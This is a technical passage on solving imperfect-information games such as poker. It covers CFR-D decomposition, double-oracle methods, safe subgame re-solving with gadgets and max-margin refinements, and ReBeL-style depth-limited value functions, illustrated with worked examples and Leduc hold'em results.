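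Some of the usual ways to speed up CFR also help less here. CFR+, a variant of CFR, often converges at a rate of about 1/T in practice, but when Burch used it in the trunk of CFR-D, preliminary tests showed only the ordinary 1/√T. Burch connects this with kinks in the value of a subgame as a function of the trunk strategy. The one-card game has such a kink at a bluffing rate of 1/3, and the table above shows player 2 switching between always calling and always folding as player 1's rate crosses that point.

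Zhang and colleagues prove that, with suitable regret minimizers, a player's total regret in CFR stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. The proof requires the game to have a "full-reach" equilibrium, one that reaches every part of the game. When the subgames have such an equilibrium, the inner solver needs on the order of 1/ε rounds, which reduces the total for two levels to the order of 1/ε³.

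Faster hardware speeds up solving by a constant factor. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling a game into a fixed sequence of operations for a graphics processor. In the same running time, a speedup of that size reduces the error by a factor of about nine for plain CFR, but only about three for CFR-D with two levels. Many machines can also share the subgames, since the subgames do not affect each other once the ranges are fixed. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) calls this coarse-grained parallelism, because it does not speed up an individual subgame.

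### The test on Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues tested CFR-D on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) describes as an attempt to keep the strategic elements of Texas Hold'em in a tree of manageable size. The six-card deck has three ranks in two suits. Each player receives one private card and bets, then one public card appears and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

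The game has 936 information sets. Burch and colleagues made the first betting round the trunk. Five betting sequences lead from it to the second round, so there are five subgames. Each betting round has six points at which a player may have to act. With six possible private cards, the trunk has 6 × 6 = 36 information sets, and with 30 combinations of private and public card, each subgame has 6 × 30 = 180. CFR-D also stores 60 values for the roots of the subgames, just before the public card appears, six for each player in each subgame. Because it holds only one subgame in memory at a time, it needs 36 + 180 + 60 = 276 entries instead of 936. The saving has no practical use in a game this small, but the exploitability is easy to measure.

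The experimenters ran the trunk for 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 rounds, with 100 to 12,800 CFR rounds per subgame in each trunk round. They needed complete strategies to measure the result, so they then recovered the discarded subgame strategies by running another 200,000 rounds on each subgame, which took 0.8 seconds per subgame.

For any given number of trunk rounds, exploitability fell as the subgame solutions improved, then levelled off. According to Burch and colleagues, it levelled off because exploitability is the sum of errors from the trunk, the subgames and the final recovery, and more subgame rounds reduce only the subgame error. Once that error is small compared with the other two, reducing it further barely lowers exploitability.

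This suggests using equal numbers of trunk rounds, T₁, and subgame rounds, T₂, when computing time is limited. If the errors from the trunk and the subgames are about *c*/√T₁ and *c*/√T₂, their sum is smallest for a fixed product T₁ × T₂ when T₁ = T₂. The largest setting in the experiment uses 32,000 × 12,800 × 5, or about two billion, subgame rounds, which would take a little over two hours at the speed of the recovery step.

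The theorem's guarantee is very weak for this game. With the usual stakes, a player can win or lose at most 13 chips in a hand, so Δ is 26, and each player has 18 information sets in the trunk. After 32,000 rounds, the trunk term still allows an average regret of about 4.5 chips per hand, while a player who folds immediately loses only 1. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem that CFR-D gives good strategies after a feasible number of rounds, but it covers only one small game.

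### The estimate for limit hold'em

Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could solve heads-up limit hold'em in less than 16 GB of memory, whereas a complete strategy would take over 200 TB. According to Burch's thesis, the program cuts the game after the second betting round, just before the fourth public card. The trunk takes 5.6 GiB and the root values take 2.8 GiB. There are 142,155 subgames of up to 6.9 GiB each, but the program holds only one at a time, so the total is a little over 15 GiB.

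CFR-D takes much more time than CFR. If a thousand rounds were enough at each level, CFR would go through the bottom of the game a thousand times and CFR-D a million times. Burch and colleagues said this was too much time when they published the method. When Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015, they used CFR+ on many machines and stored the strategy, which took tens of terabytes. CFR-D made the memory problem solvable in principle, but for this game it was easier to find more memory than to wait for the extra rounds.

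### Methods that use a best-response oracle

Double-oracle algorithms also repeatedly solve smaller games, but their oracle returns a player's best reply in the whole game, whereas CFR-D's returns an equilibrium of a subgame. As with the simultaneous-move games above, the program adds these best replies to a small restricted game and solves it again, until no reply does better than the current solution. That solution is then an equilibrium of the whole game.

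In a game with several decisions, the number of complete plans becomes a problem. *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which player 1 openly chooses one of two copies of rock-paper-scissors, which both players then play. Player 1 has six plans. Player 2 has nine, because each plan must name a move for both copies, and this number grows exponentially with the number of copies. The paper reports tests on this game of PSRO, a widely used version of double oracle that mixes complete plans. PSRO added all nine of player 2's plans in 122 of 150 runs.

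Their own algorithm, extensive-form double oracle (XDO), instead restricts the actions at each information set. An action is available if any best reply so far has used it, and players can mix freely between the available actions at every decision. CFR or a similar method solves this restricted game. Every iteration except the last must add a new action somewhere, so there are at most as many iterations as information sets, counting the ends of the game. If the oracle's best replies are within ε₁ of the optimum and the restricted game's solution is an ε₂-Nash pair, the final result is an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash pair of the whole game.

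On Leduc hold'em, XDO reached an exploitability of 0.1, summed over both players, in less than a twentieth of the iterations PSRO needed. XDO's restricted games are larger, though, so its iterations take more computation. McAleer and colleagues therefore also counted the positions each algorithm visited, on a version of Leduc with every action duplicated. XDO beat CFR+ there, mostly because it rarely adds the duplicates, while CFR+ has to update them all. The advantage shrank when the oracle picked at random among equally good replies, which brings in more duplicates.

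Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, found that the work XDO needs in the worst case is exponential in the number of restricted games, *k*. XDO solves each restricted game to half the error allowed for the previous one, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. After ten restricted games, the next one may therefore need about a million times as many rounds as the first. Their alternative, AdaDO, uses the size of the current restricted game to set how long CFR runs before computing another best reply. The work it needs grows as *k* × A × X³/ε², where X is the number of information sets in the final restricted game.

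The corresponding figure for CFR, with all |S| information sets of the game, is |S|³ × A/ε². Double oracle therefore has the better guarantee when *k* × X³ is smaller than |S|³. With 20 restricted games, this requires the last one to contain at most about 37% of the game's information sets. Tang and colleagues describe this comparison as the first theoretical account of when double oracle beats regret minimization. However, it is based on worst-case bounds, and both algorithms usually do much better than their bounds.

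Double-oracle programs also discard work, because they usually restart from zero after each expansion. Tang and colleagues carried over the old regrets for existing actions, which sped up convergence in most of their games, although they could not prove that it must. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, calculate the weight a new strategy would have had if it had been available from the first round. They need only the opponent's average strategy for this, since a strategy's total past payoff equals its payoff against that average times the number of rounds. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one would have earned a weight of 3, the players continue with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 instead of restarting at 1/3 each. CFR-D cannot do the same for its subgames, because it restarts them when the ranges have changed, and the past payoffs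 were computed for the old ranges.

Whether CFR-D or double oracle saves more depends on the game. Burch mentions security games, in which one player chooses a path and the other chooses places to guard. The number of paths is enormous, but a few hundred strategies may be enough for a good solution, and double oracle then saves both time and memory. If an equilibrium needs most of the actions, the restricted game grows to nearly the size of the original and double oracle saves nothing. CFR-D saves the same amount of memory in either case, but it always takes extra time.

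The two approaches can also be combined by using a double-oracle program as the inner solver of CFR-D. XDO fills in arbitrary actions at information sets outside the restricted game, which does no harm to an equilibrium that never reaches them. CFR-D needs correct values for those sets too, so XDO would have to compute best responses there before passing values up to the trunk.

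## How can one subgame be re-solved without weakening the whole strategy?

CFR-D gives a program a strategy for the trunk and a list of root values, but no moves for the subgames, so the program has to work out how to play each subgame it reaches. A program with a blueprint, a complete but usually coarse strategy computed before play, already has moves for the subgame but may have time to find better ones. Both programs re-solve the subgame, and the new moves should not make the whole strategy easier to beat.

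The obvious method, which can fail badly, is to assume that both players followed the old strategies in the trunk, compute their ranges and solve the subgame for those ranges. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate the failure with their coin game. As before, the opponent either sells the coin, gaining 50 cents with heads and losing 50 cents with tails, or lets the program guess for a stake of one dollar. In this version the program may also forfeit, which pays the opponent a dollar.

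In the blueprint, the opponent offers the guess with 3/4 of the heads and 1/2 of the tails. The program guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. So 60% of the coins the program has to guess show heads, and its best reply to these ranges is to guess heads every time. The opponent can then sell every heads for 50 cents and offer every tails for a dollar, which averages 75 cents. The same plan averages only 50 cents against the blueprint, and the game is worth 0. Re-solving has therefore raised the program's exploitability from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the program no longer makes the obviously bad move of forfeiting. Re-solving against the blueprint's ranges in this way is called unsafe re-solving. Re-solving is safe if it cannot make the whole strategy more exploitable, apart from solving error.

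### The re-solving gadget

Burch and colleagues make re-solving safe with one stored number for each of the opponent's information sets at the root of the subgame: the counterfactual value that the opponent could get there against the old strategy. The program then solves a gadget game, which is the subgame with an extra choice in front of it:

1. Chance picks a root position, with a probability proportional to how often chance and the program's own earlier moves lead there.
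2. The opponent, who sees only their own information set, either stops or enters the subgame.
3. An opponent who stops collects the stored value. After entering, both players continue under the ordinary rules.

The program keeps its own strategy from the solution and discards the opponent's. If it needs strategies for both sides, it builds a second gadget with the roles reversed. The construction does not use the opponent's range, so the program does not have to estimate how the opponent played in the trunk.

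The one-card game shows how this recovers a deleted strategy. CFR-D's average root values there approach 5/6 for betting the ace and −1/2 for betting the king. Chance deals each card with probability 1/2, so the payoffs for stopping are twice these values, 5/3 and −1. (In general, the weights of the root positions add up to *k*. The program divides the weights by *k* to get probabilities and multiplies all payoffs by *k* to compensate.) If the program calls with probability *c*, entering earns the opponent 1 + *c* with the ace and 1 − 3*c* with the king. Entering is better than stopping with the ace if *c* is above 2/3 and with the king if *c* is below 2/3. The only solution is therefore to call with probability 2/3, which is the equilibrium strategy.

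The gadget also rules out the reply "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium the stored value is 0 for each of the opponent's three moves, so an opponent who had chosen paper would enter the subgame and win 1. Only the equal mixture keeps all three values at 0.

### Why the whole strategy gets no worse

The first of the proof's two parts is Theorem 1 of Burch and colleagues. It shows that if the opponent's best reply to the new strategy earns no more than before at every root information set, the opponent's best result in the whole game is no higher than before.

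We can show this by working upwards from the roots through the opponent's information sets. Counterfactual values leave out the opponent's own earlier moves, and the program's earlier moves have not changed. The best-reply values at the roots have not risen, by assumption, and those at sets that cannot lead to the subgame have not changed. At any earlier set, the value of each action is a sum of later values and payoffs, none of which has risen, so the value of the best action has not risen either. This holds up to the start of the game, where the value is the most that the opponent can earn against the whole strategy.

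The calculation allows for the opponent changing any move in the trunk, a possibility the unsafe method ignores. It also works if the program replaces its strategy in several separate subgames at once, since no root value has risen in any of them. This matters because, as Brown and Sandholm point out, re-solving whichever subgame comes up in play amounts to re-solving all of them.

The second part shows that a solution of the gadget meets the condition of the theorem. The program could keep its old strategy, and then the opponent would gain nothing by entering instead of stopping. In equilibrium the opponent therefore gets exactly the stored values in total. If the new strategy let the opponent get more than the stored value at one root set, the opponent could enter there, stop everywhere else and get more than this total, which would contradict the equilibrium.

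### The error bound

Real programs have only approximate values and approximate solutions. Let n be the number of the opponent's information sets at the root. Let ε_S be the most by which a stored value can fall below what the opponent could actually earn there against the old strategy, and let ε_R be the exploitability of the new strategy in the gadget. Burch and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that re-solving raises the exploitability of the program's strategy by at most

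(n − 1) × ε_S + ε_R

(In their summary of the result they count both players' root sets, but the proof needs only the opponent's.)

The proof compares what the opponent can earn at each root set before and after. Call these amounts old(I) and new(I), where new(I) includes the option to stop. Stopping is always possible, so

new(I) ≥ stored(I) ≥ old(I) − ε_S

The program could also have kept its old strategy, so the total over all root sets satisfies

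sum of new(I) ≤ sum of old(I) + ε_R

In the worst case, new(I) is below old(I) by ε_S at n − 1 of the root sets. At the remaining set, new(I) can then exceed old(I) by (n − 1) × ε_S + ε_R within the limit on the total, and an opponent who always plays towards that set gains the whole excess.

A subgame of Leduc hold'em has six root sets for each player. With ε_S = 0.001 and ε_R = 0.002, re-solving can add at most 5 × 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.007. A program that still has the old strategy can lower this bound by computing the opponent's exact best-reply values against it. Then stored(I) equals old(I), so the first term is zero and only the error in solving the gadget remains.

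### What happened in Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues started from an almost exact equilibrium of Leduc, exploitable for less than 2.5 × 10^−11 chips per hand. They kept the trunk strategy and the root values, deleted everything after the first betting round and re-solved all five subgames. With the gadget, exploitability fell towards zero at the expected rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of CFR rounds. With unsafe re-solving, it levelled off near 0.080 chips per hand. Re-solving with the gadget was only about a tenth of a percent slower. Solving took between one millisecond for 100 rounds and 25 seconds for 6.4 million.

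In a second test, Burch and colleagues tried to improve a poor strategy. They computed a blueprint for a simplified Leduc in which a player holding a jack cannot tell whether the public card is a queen or a king, and a player holding a king cannot tell a jack from a queen. In the full game, this blueprint was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving without the simplification reduced this to 0.33 within 200 rounds and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. Unsafe re-solving was still at 0.39 after 6,250 rounds. They consider it a coincidence that this is so close to the original figure, because in other situations the unsafe result can be better than the blueprint or much worse.

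The unsafe strategy still did slightly better in direct play against the old blueprint, by about 0.004 chips per hand. This is expected, because the unsafe method assumes the opponent follows the blueprint in the trunk, and here the opponent did.

The gadget does not guarantee the improvement in the second test. The blueprint is always a solution because it concedes exactly the stored values. In the coin game, these values are 0 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The program can hold the opponent to them with any strategy that guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time, including one that forfeits the remaining quarter.

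### Maximizing the margin

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) replaces this pass-or-fail condition with a quantity to maximize, the subgame margin. The margin at a root information set is the stored value minus the value the opponent can achieve there against the new strategy, and the subgame margin is the smallest of these. Re-solving is safe if the subgame margin is not negative, and max-margin re-solving makes it as large as possible.

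A program can find this strategy with a different gadget, which removes the option to stop. The gadget subtracts the stored value of each root set from all payoffs that follow it, and lets the opponent, rather than chance, choose the root set at the start. The opponent picks the set where the program has improved least, so the program's best strategy is the one with the largest minimum improvement.

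The method guarantees that if the opponent's best reply to the new strategy reaches the subgame, exploitability falls by at least the subgame margin times the probability that chance and the program lead to the root set in question. In the coin game, max-margin re-solving guesses heads with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 3/8. Offering the guess now earns the opponent −1/4 with heads and 1/4 with tails, both 1/4 less than before. The opponent still sells the heads and offers the tails, for an average of 0.375 instead of 0.5. This reduction of 0.125 equals the guaranteed minimum, which is the margin of 1/4 times the 1/2 probability of tails.

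Ha (2016), in *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker*, reports a test by the same group with an improved version of Nyx, a poker program that finished second in the no-limit event of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They re-solved about 2,000 subgames at the start of the last betting round, with 10,000 rounds of CFR+ each. The average subgame margin was −518.5 thousandths of a big blind for unsafe re-solving, 8.79 for the re-solving gadget and 101.49 for max-margin. (A big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt.)

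A negative margin means that the opponent can do better with at least one holding, but this weakens the strategy only if it is worthwhile for the opponent to reach the subgame with that holding. A positive margin reduces exploitability only if the opponent's best reply enters the subgame. The test shows that the three methods differ a great deal in what they can guarantee, but it does not measure their exploitability, which is how much each would lose to a perfect opponent.

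### Crediting the opponent's earlier mistakes

In the coin game, max-margin re-solving guards unnecessarily against an opponent who has heads and lets the program guess. That opponent could sell for 50 cents instead, so letting the program guess is a mistake unless the move earns at least as much. Against the blueprint, the move earns 0. Brown and Sandholm call the 50-cent difference a gift. The program can let the value of the move rise by that much without giving the opponent a reason to make it, so the program can guess tails more often.

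Reach re-solving increases a root set's stored value by the gifts on the path to that set. It works with both gadgets. In the coin game, if selling ends the game at once, the stored value for heads rises from 0 to 1/2, and the value for tails stays at 1/2. The table compares the resulting strategies. Since the game is worth 0, the program's exploitability is what the opponent can earn on average.

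| Method | Guess heads, guess tails, forfeit | Opponent's payoff from offering heads, tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving, best solution | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Max-margin | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | −1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Re-solving with gifts, best solution | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0 |

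The last row is the equilibrium strategy. Max-margin does not find it, even with gifts, because its objective is to lower the opponent's payoff equally for both sides of the coin, although any payoff up to 1/2 for offering heads is harmless. The re-solving gadget allows the equilibrium strategy but also allows others.

A program that re-solves several subgames must not use the full value of the same gift in each one. Suppose that after the opponent offers the guess, a public coin toss decides which of two identical subgames follows, and that the blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both. Offering heads earns the opponent 0 on average, and selling it earns 0.5. If the program re-solves only the first subgame, it can let the value of heads there rise to 1, because that subgame comes up only half the time and the average rises only to 0.5. If it does the same in the second, offering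 heads earns 1 on average, more than selling does. Letting the value rise only to 0.5 in each subgame avoids this.

Gifts can also shrink if selling leads to another subgame, because the program would re-solve that one too, and the opponent might then get only 0.25 from selling heads. Crediting the gift at its blueprint value still cannot make the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, provided the shares add up correctly. But to guarantee an improvement, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound that compares the opponent's move only with alternatives that end the game immediately.

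*A Time and Space Efficient Algorithm for Approximately Solving Large Imperfect Information Games* (Jackson, 2014) had already used values from outside the subgame. Jackson's program keeps the path from the start of the game to the subgame, and wherever a player could leave this path, it inserts a payoff equal to the value of continuing under the old strategy. The program's own moves on the path are fixed, but the opponent can change theirs. If one subgame is missing from an equilibrium, this method recovers the equilibrium. In Jackson's test on Leduc poker, the recovered strategies were exploitable for 0.93 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 0.49 for a solution of the whole game and 38.53 for unsafe re-solving.

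Jackson's guarantee no longer holds if the old strategy comes from a simplified game, because the inserted payoffs are then wrong. Brown and Sandholm add that the method is not correct in theory when a program applies it during play to whichever subgame it reaches. The payoffs outside that subgame assume the old strategy, but the program would also have re-solved any other subgame it reached.

### Measurements in larger poker games

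Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in two shortened forms of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can choose among several bet sizes. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third. The blueprints came from simplified games that sort last-round hands into a limited number of buckets and treat all hands in a bucket alike. The program then re-solved the last round without buckets. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The flop game is the larger of two versions they tested.

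| Method | Flop, 200 buckets | Flop, 2,000 buckets | Flop, 30,000 buckets | Turn, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Max-margin with unsplit gifts | 130.3 | 66.8 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
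| Re-solving with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimated values, gifts and uncertainty | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Max-margin beat the re-solving gadget in every column. Gifts helped only a little, because Brown and Sandholm had to divide each one among as many as 1,755 sets of public cards, and many of the resulting subgames had no use for their share. Giving every subgame the full gift loses some of the theoretical guarantees but lowered exploitability in all four columns. (In at least one other test, scaling up the gifts too far made it worse.)

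Unsafe re-solving beat all the strictly safe methods in three columns, often by a wide margin. In the fourth, it made a fairly good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A program could not predict which result it would get.

The last two rows give up the strict guarantee in a different way. The safe methods store what the opponent could earn against a possibly poor blueprint, so the opponent may keep earning that much. Brown and Sandholm instead store an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. A simplified game can provide good estimates even when its strategies are poor. In one test, a simplified game 0.02% the size of the full one produced strategies that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 and 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its estimate of what the second player should win was 35 thousandths, and the correct figure was 37. For games without private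 actions, Brown and Sandholm prove that the exploitability after max-margin re-solving with such estimates is at most twice the largest estimation error above the lowest achievable by re-solving the subgames.

Treating the estimates as exact can still lead to a worse strategy. Suppose the stored values of two root sets are 1 and 10. One strategy would lower them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would change them to 1.01 and 0. Every safe method chooses the first, although the second is almost certainly better if the estimates are uncertain. The method in the last row of the table therefore treats each stored value as a random draw around the estimate, and only the opponent sees the draw.

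### Equally good solutions that are not equally good

The re-solving gadget usually has many solutions, and its rules give the program no reason to prefer one over another. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the consequences with a version of matching pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the program then chooses heads, chooses tails or forfeits. The program gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. In equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails equally often, and the program earns 1/2 on average.

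Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads half the time. It earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails, so its exploitability is 1. These two payoffs become the stored values, and the opponent will stop at both root sets as long as the program earns at least 0 against heads and at least −1/2 against tails. Many strategies do so:

| Forfeit, heads, tails | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability |
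|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (blueprint) | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 3/4, 1/4 (max-margin) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 (equilibrium) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Once the opponent stops everywhere in the gadget, the program never uses its moves, so even forfeiting doesn't lower its payoff. In the real game the opponent cannot stop, so strategies with the same payoff in the gadget can have different payoffs.

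Max-margin's only solution here is not the equilibrium. It improves on the blueprint by 3/4 against each of the opponent's moves, so the program still does worse against tails, as the blueprint did. Kubíček and colleagues conclude that max-margin, which researchers had long regarded as strictly better than the re-solving gadget, can exclude the best strategies because it measures improvement from a poor starting point. Every max-margin solution also solves the re-solving gadget, but some solutions of the re-solving gadget are not max-margin solutions.

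This may explain why re-solving did better than max-margin in early experiments with DeepStack, a poker program from 2017. Researchers had previously attributed the difference to inaccurate estimates of the values at the bottom of the search, but all the values in the example above are exact.

With some blueprints, neither gadget can find a good strategy. If the program's blueprint in rock-paper-scissors is always to play rock, it wins 1 against scissors, and only rock preserves that payoff, so both gadgets return the blueprint, which always loses to paper. An opponent who chooses scissors against this blueprint gives up 2 compared with paper. If such gifts are credited in full, the opponent's stored value is 1 for every move, and max-margin returns the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors. In larger games, however, measuring gifts usually requires information from outside the subgame.

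### Making the opponent enter occasionally

Kubíček and colleagues propose a refinement that changes the gadget only slightly. The opponent has to enter the subgame from every root set with at least a tiny probability, ε times a weight fixed in advance, and the program's strategy is the limit as ε goes to zero. This strategy, which they call a gadget game sequential equilibrium, is still an ordinary equilibrium of the gadget, so it is safe. But the program's moves now affect its payoff at every root set, and it chooses, among the safe strategies, one that does best against an opponent who enters according to the weights.

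In matching pennies, this refinement rules out forfeiting but does not guarantee the equilibrium. With equal weights on heads and tails, every mixture of the two earns 1/2 on average, so always choosing heads is also allowed. Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every ordinary solution, there are weights for which some refined solution does at least as well at every root set. With suitable weights, the refinement therefore keeps at least one of the best solutions.

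The recommended weights are proportional to how often the opponent's blueprint reaches each root set. Unsafe re-solving also uses these frequencies, but relies on them completely. Here they only help choose between strategies that are already safe, so a wrong guess about the opponent cannot make the program more exploitable than its blueprint.

The refinement needs only small changes to existing solvers. In CFR, the opponent's choice between stopping and entering mixes the usual regret-matching choice with a small share of the fixed weights. With linear programming, the solver adds the weights, multiplied by a small ε, to the objective and checks whether the solution is still optimal at ε = 0. If not, it reduces ε and solves again.

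Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a small version of the bluffing game Liar's dice. For each game they used 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and 20 random ones. The refined solutions were never worse than the unrefined ones and often better, with exploitability falling by more than 50% in some cases. Refinement improved the re-solving gadget more than max-margin. Without it, max-margin was often better, as earlier work had found, but in Leduc the refined re-solving gadget outperformed max-margin.

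Unsafe re-solving did well when the blueprint was poor but did worse as the blueprint improved. The refined re-solving gadget with blueprint weights performed about as well as unsafe re-solving, without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. CFR needed more iterations to converge with the refinement, but stopping early still gave results no worse than the ordinary gadget's.

They also played the methods against each other in larger versions of two of the games, seven-card Goofspiel and Liar's dice with two dice per player. The programs re-solved at every decision, looking one move ahead and using learned values beyond that. Each method's score was its win rate against its toughest opponent. In Goofspiel, unsafe re-solving did well, while max-margin did poorly with any weights. In Liar's dice, the results were reversed. The re-solving gadget with blueprint weights did consistently well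 in both games.

These matches are weaker evidence of safety than the exploitability tests. None of the programs tried to exploit its opponent, so a strategy with a serious weakness could still win. Kubíček and colleagues describe the scores as a very limited approximation of exploitability. The evidence for the refinement is much stronger in the smaller games, where they could compute the best reply exactly, but they have not yet tested it in Texas hold'em.

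## What can stand in for the inner solver when a subgame is too large?

CFR-D saves memory by solving every subgame again in every round of the trunk. For heads-up limit hold'em, that means more than 100,000 solves per round, and in no-limit games, where players can choose among many bet sizes, the subgames are far larger. Depth-limited solving keeps CFR-D's trunk but replaces the inner solver with an estimate of the values the solver would have returned. Chess programs similarly look a number of moves ahead and then score the position instead of playing the game out.

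### Why one number per position is not enough

A chess program needs only one number for each position at the depth limit. One number is not enough in doubled-scissors, because all three positions after player 1's move have an equilibrium value of 0, so the search gives good and bad mixtures the same score.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) explain the failure in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. A fixed number for each position is correct only if the opponent's play below the limit is also fixed. If player 2 always played rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, player 1 would earn 0 on average with any mixture, and the zeros would be right. But player 2's best reply changes with player 1's mixture. Either the estimate has to depend on that mixture, or the depth-limited game has to let the opponent respond to it. Programs have used both approaches.

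### Estimating values from both players' ranges

Like CFR-D's inner solver, a range-based value function takes a public state and both players' ranges and returns a value for every private holding. The table shows the first rounds of regret matching in doubled-scissors with a perfect such function. All triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Player 1's mixture | Player 2's best reply | Values returned |
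|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | rock | 0, 1, −2 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | scissors | 2, −2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | paper | −1, 0, 2 |
| 4 | 0.47, 0.19, 0.33 | rock | 0, 1, −2 |

The values change every round because the ranges do, and the average of the mixtures approaches 0.4, 0.4, 0.2.

In practice the function is a neural network. It needs both players' ranges as input because the public history alone does not determine a value (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). For Texas Hold'em, ReBeL's network takes 2,660 numbers: 1,326 probabilities for each player and eight numbers that describe the public cards, the pot and the players' turns. It returns 1,326 values for one player.

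The estimate assumes that both players play well beyond the depth limit. That suits a program looking for an equilibrium, but it is a disadvantage against a weak opponent. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) use such a function to exploit an opponent with a known strategy. They point out that a function trained for that opponent would do better, but training one for every opponent would take too much computation.

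### Which value functions are valid

A value function can give the correct value for every trunk strategy and still lead CFR to a bad result, as happened in the matching-pennies game where player 1 could give away 1,000. Kovařík and colleagues therefore sort value functions by where their values have to be correct.

| Kind of value function | Where its values are correct | What it is enough for |
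|---|---|---|
| Reachably optimal | information sets that the current strategies reach | finding the value of a given trunk strategy |
| Counterfactually optimal | also those that a player could reach by changing only their own moves | CFR and best responses |
| Universally optimal | all information sets, even if both players would have to deviate | also minimax search, as in chess |

CFR with a counterfactually optimal value function is provably an instance of CFR-D and inherits its guarantee. With a reachably optimal value function, the solutions of the depth-limited game are exactly the trunk parts of the full game's equilibria, but CFR is not guaranteed to find them. A program can compute universally optimal values by mixing a small share of random moves into the trunk strategies, solving the subgames, and taking the limit as that share goes to zero.

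A network also needs a definite target to learn, but a subgame may have several valid sets of values. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and player 2 then tries to avoid a match. Every reply is optimal for player 2. If player 2 always says heads, player 1's heads is worth 1 and tails −1, and if player 2 always says tails, the values are reversed. A network that sees both answers in its training data will learn something close to their average, 0 and 0, which is also valid here because player 2 could say heads and tails equally often. Kovařík and colleagues could not prove that such averages are always valid, and they found a game in which averaging two optimal pairs of subgame strategies gives a pair that is not optimal.

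This did not cause trouble in their experiments on five-card Goofspiel, Oshi-Zumo and Leduc hold'em. They assigned random strategies to the trunk, solved the subgames with 1,000 rounds of CFR+, and trained small networks on the results. CFR+ with a good network then reached an exploitability below 0.01, similar to that of CFR+ on the whole game. With a function that always returned the same number, exploitability was 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 in the three games, respectively. Exploitability fell closely with the network's error, so the error is a useful guide in games where computing exploitability takes too much computation.

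The networks worked even on the ranges that CFR queries, which differ a great deal from the random ones in their training data. They did worse when the training data left out an entire public state. The largest error on the missing state was about 0.1 in Oshi-Zumo and 0.08 in Leduc, but 2.6 in Goofspiel, which has only nine public states at the depth limit to learn from.

### How ReBeL trains its value function

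Random ranges become a poor source of training data as games grow. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare it to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. ReBeL instead trains on situations that come up when it plays against itself:

1. Starting from the current public belief state, it builds a subgame a few moves deep. In poker, this runs to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs T rounds of CFR-D on this subgame. In every round the network supplies the values at the depth limit for that round's ranges.
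3. It averages the values at the root over the T rounds and adds the result to the network's training data.
4. It picks one of the T rounds at random and follows that round's strategies to a position at the depth limit. One of the players makes a random move 25% of the time, so that the program also sees situations its strategies avoid.
5. The public belief state there becomes the new starting point, and the procedure repeats until the game ends.

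At first the network's value estimates are useless. But the last subgames contain real payoffs and can be solved without estimates, so the network first learns correct values for the end of the game and can then learn those for earlier stages.

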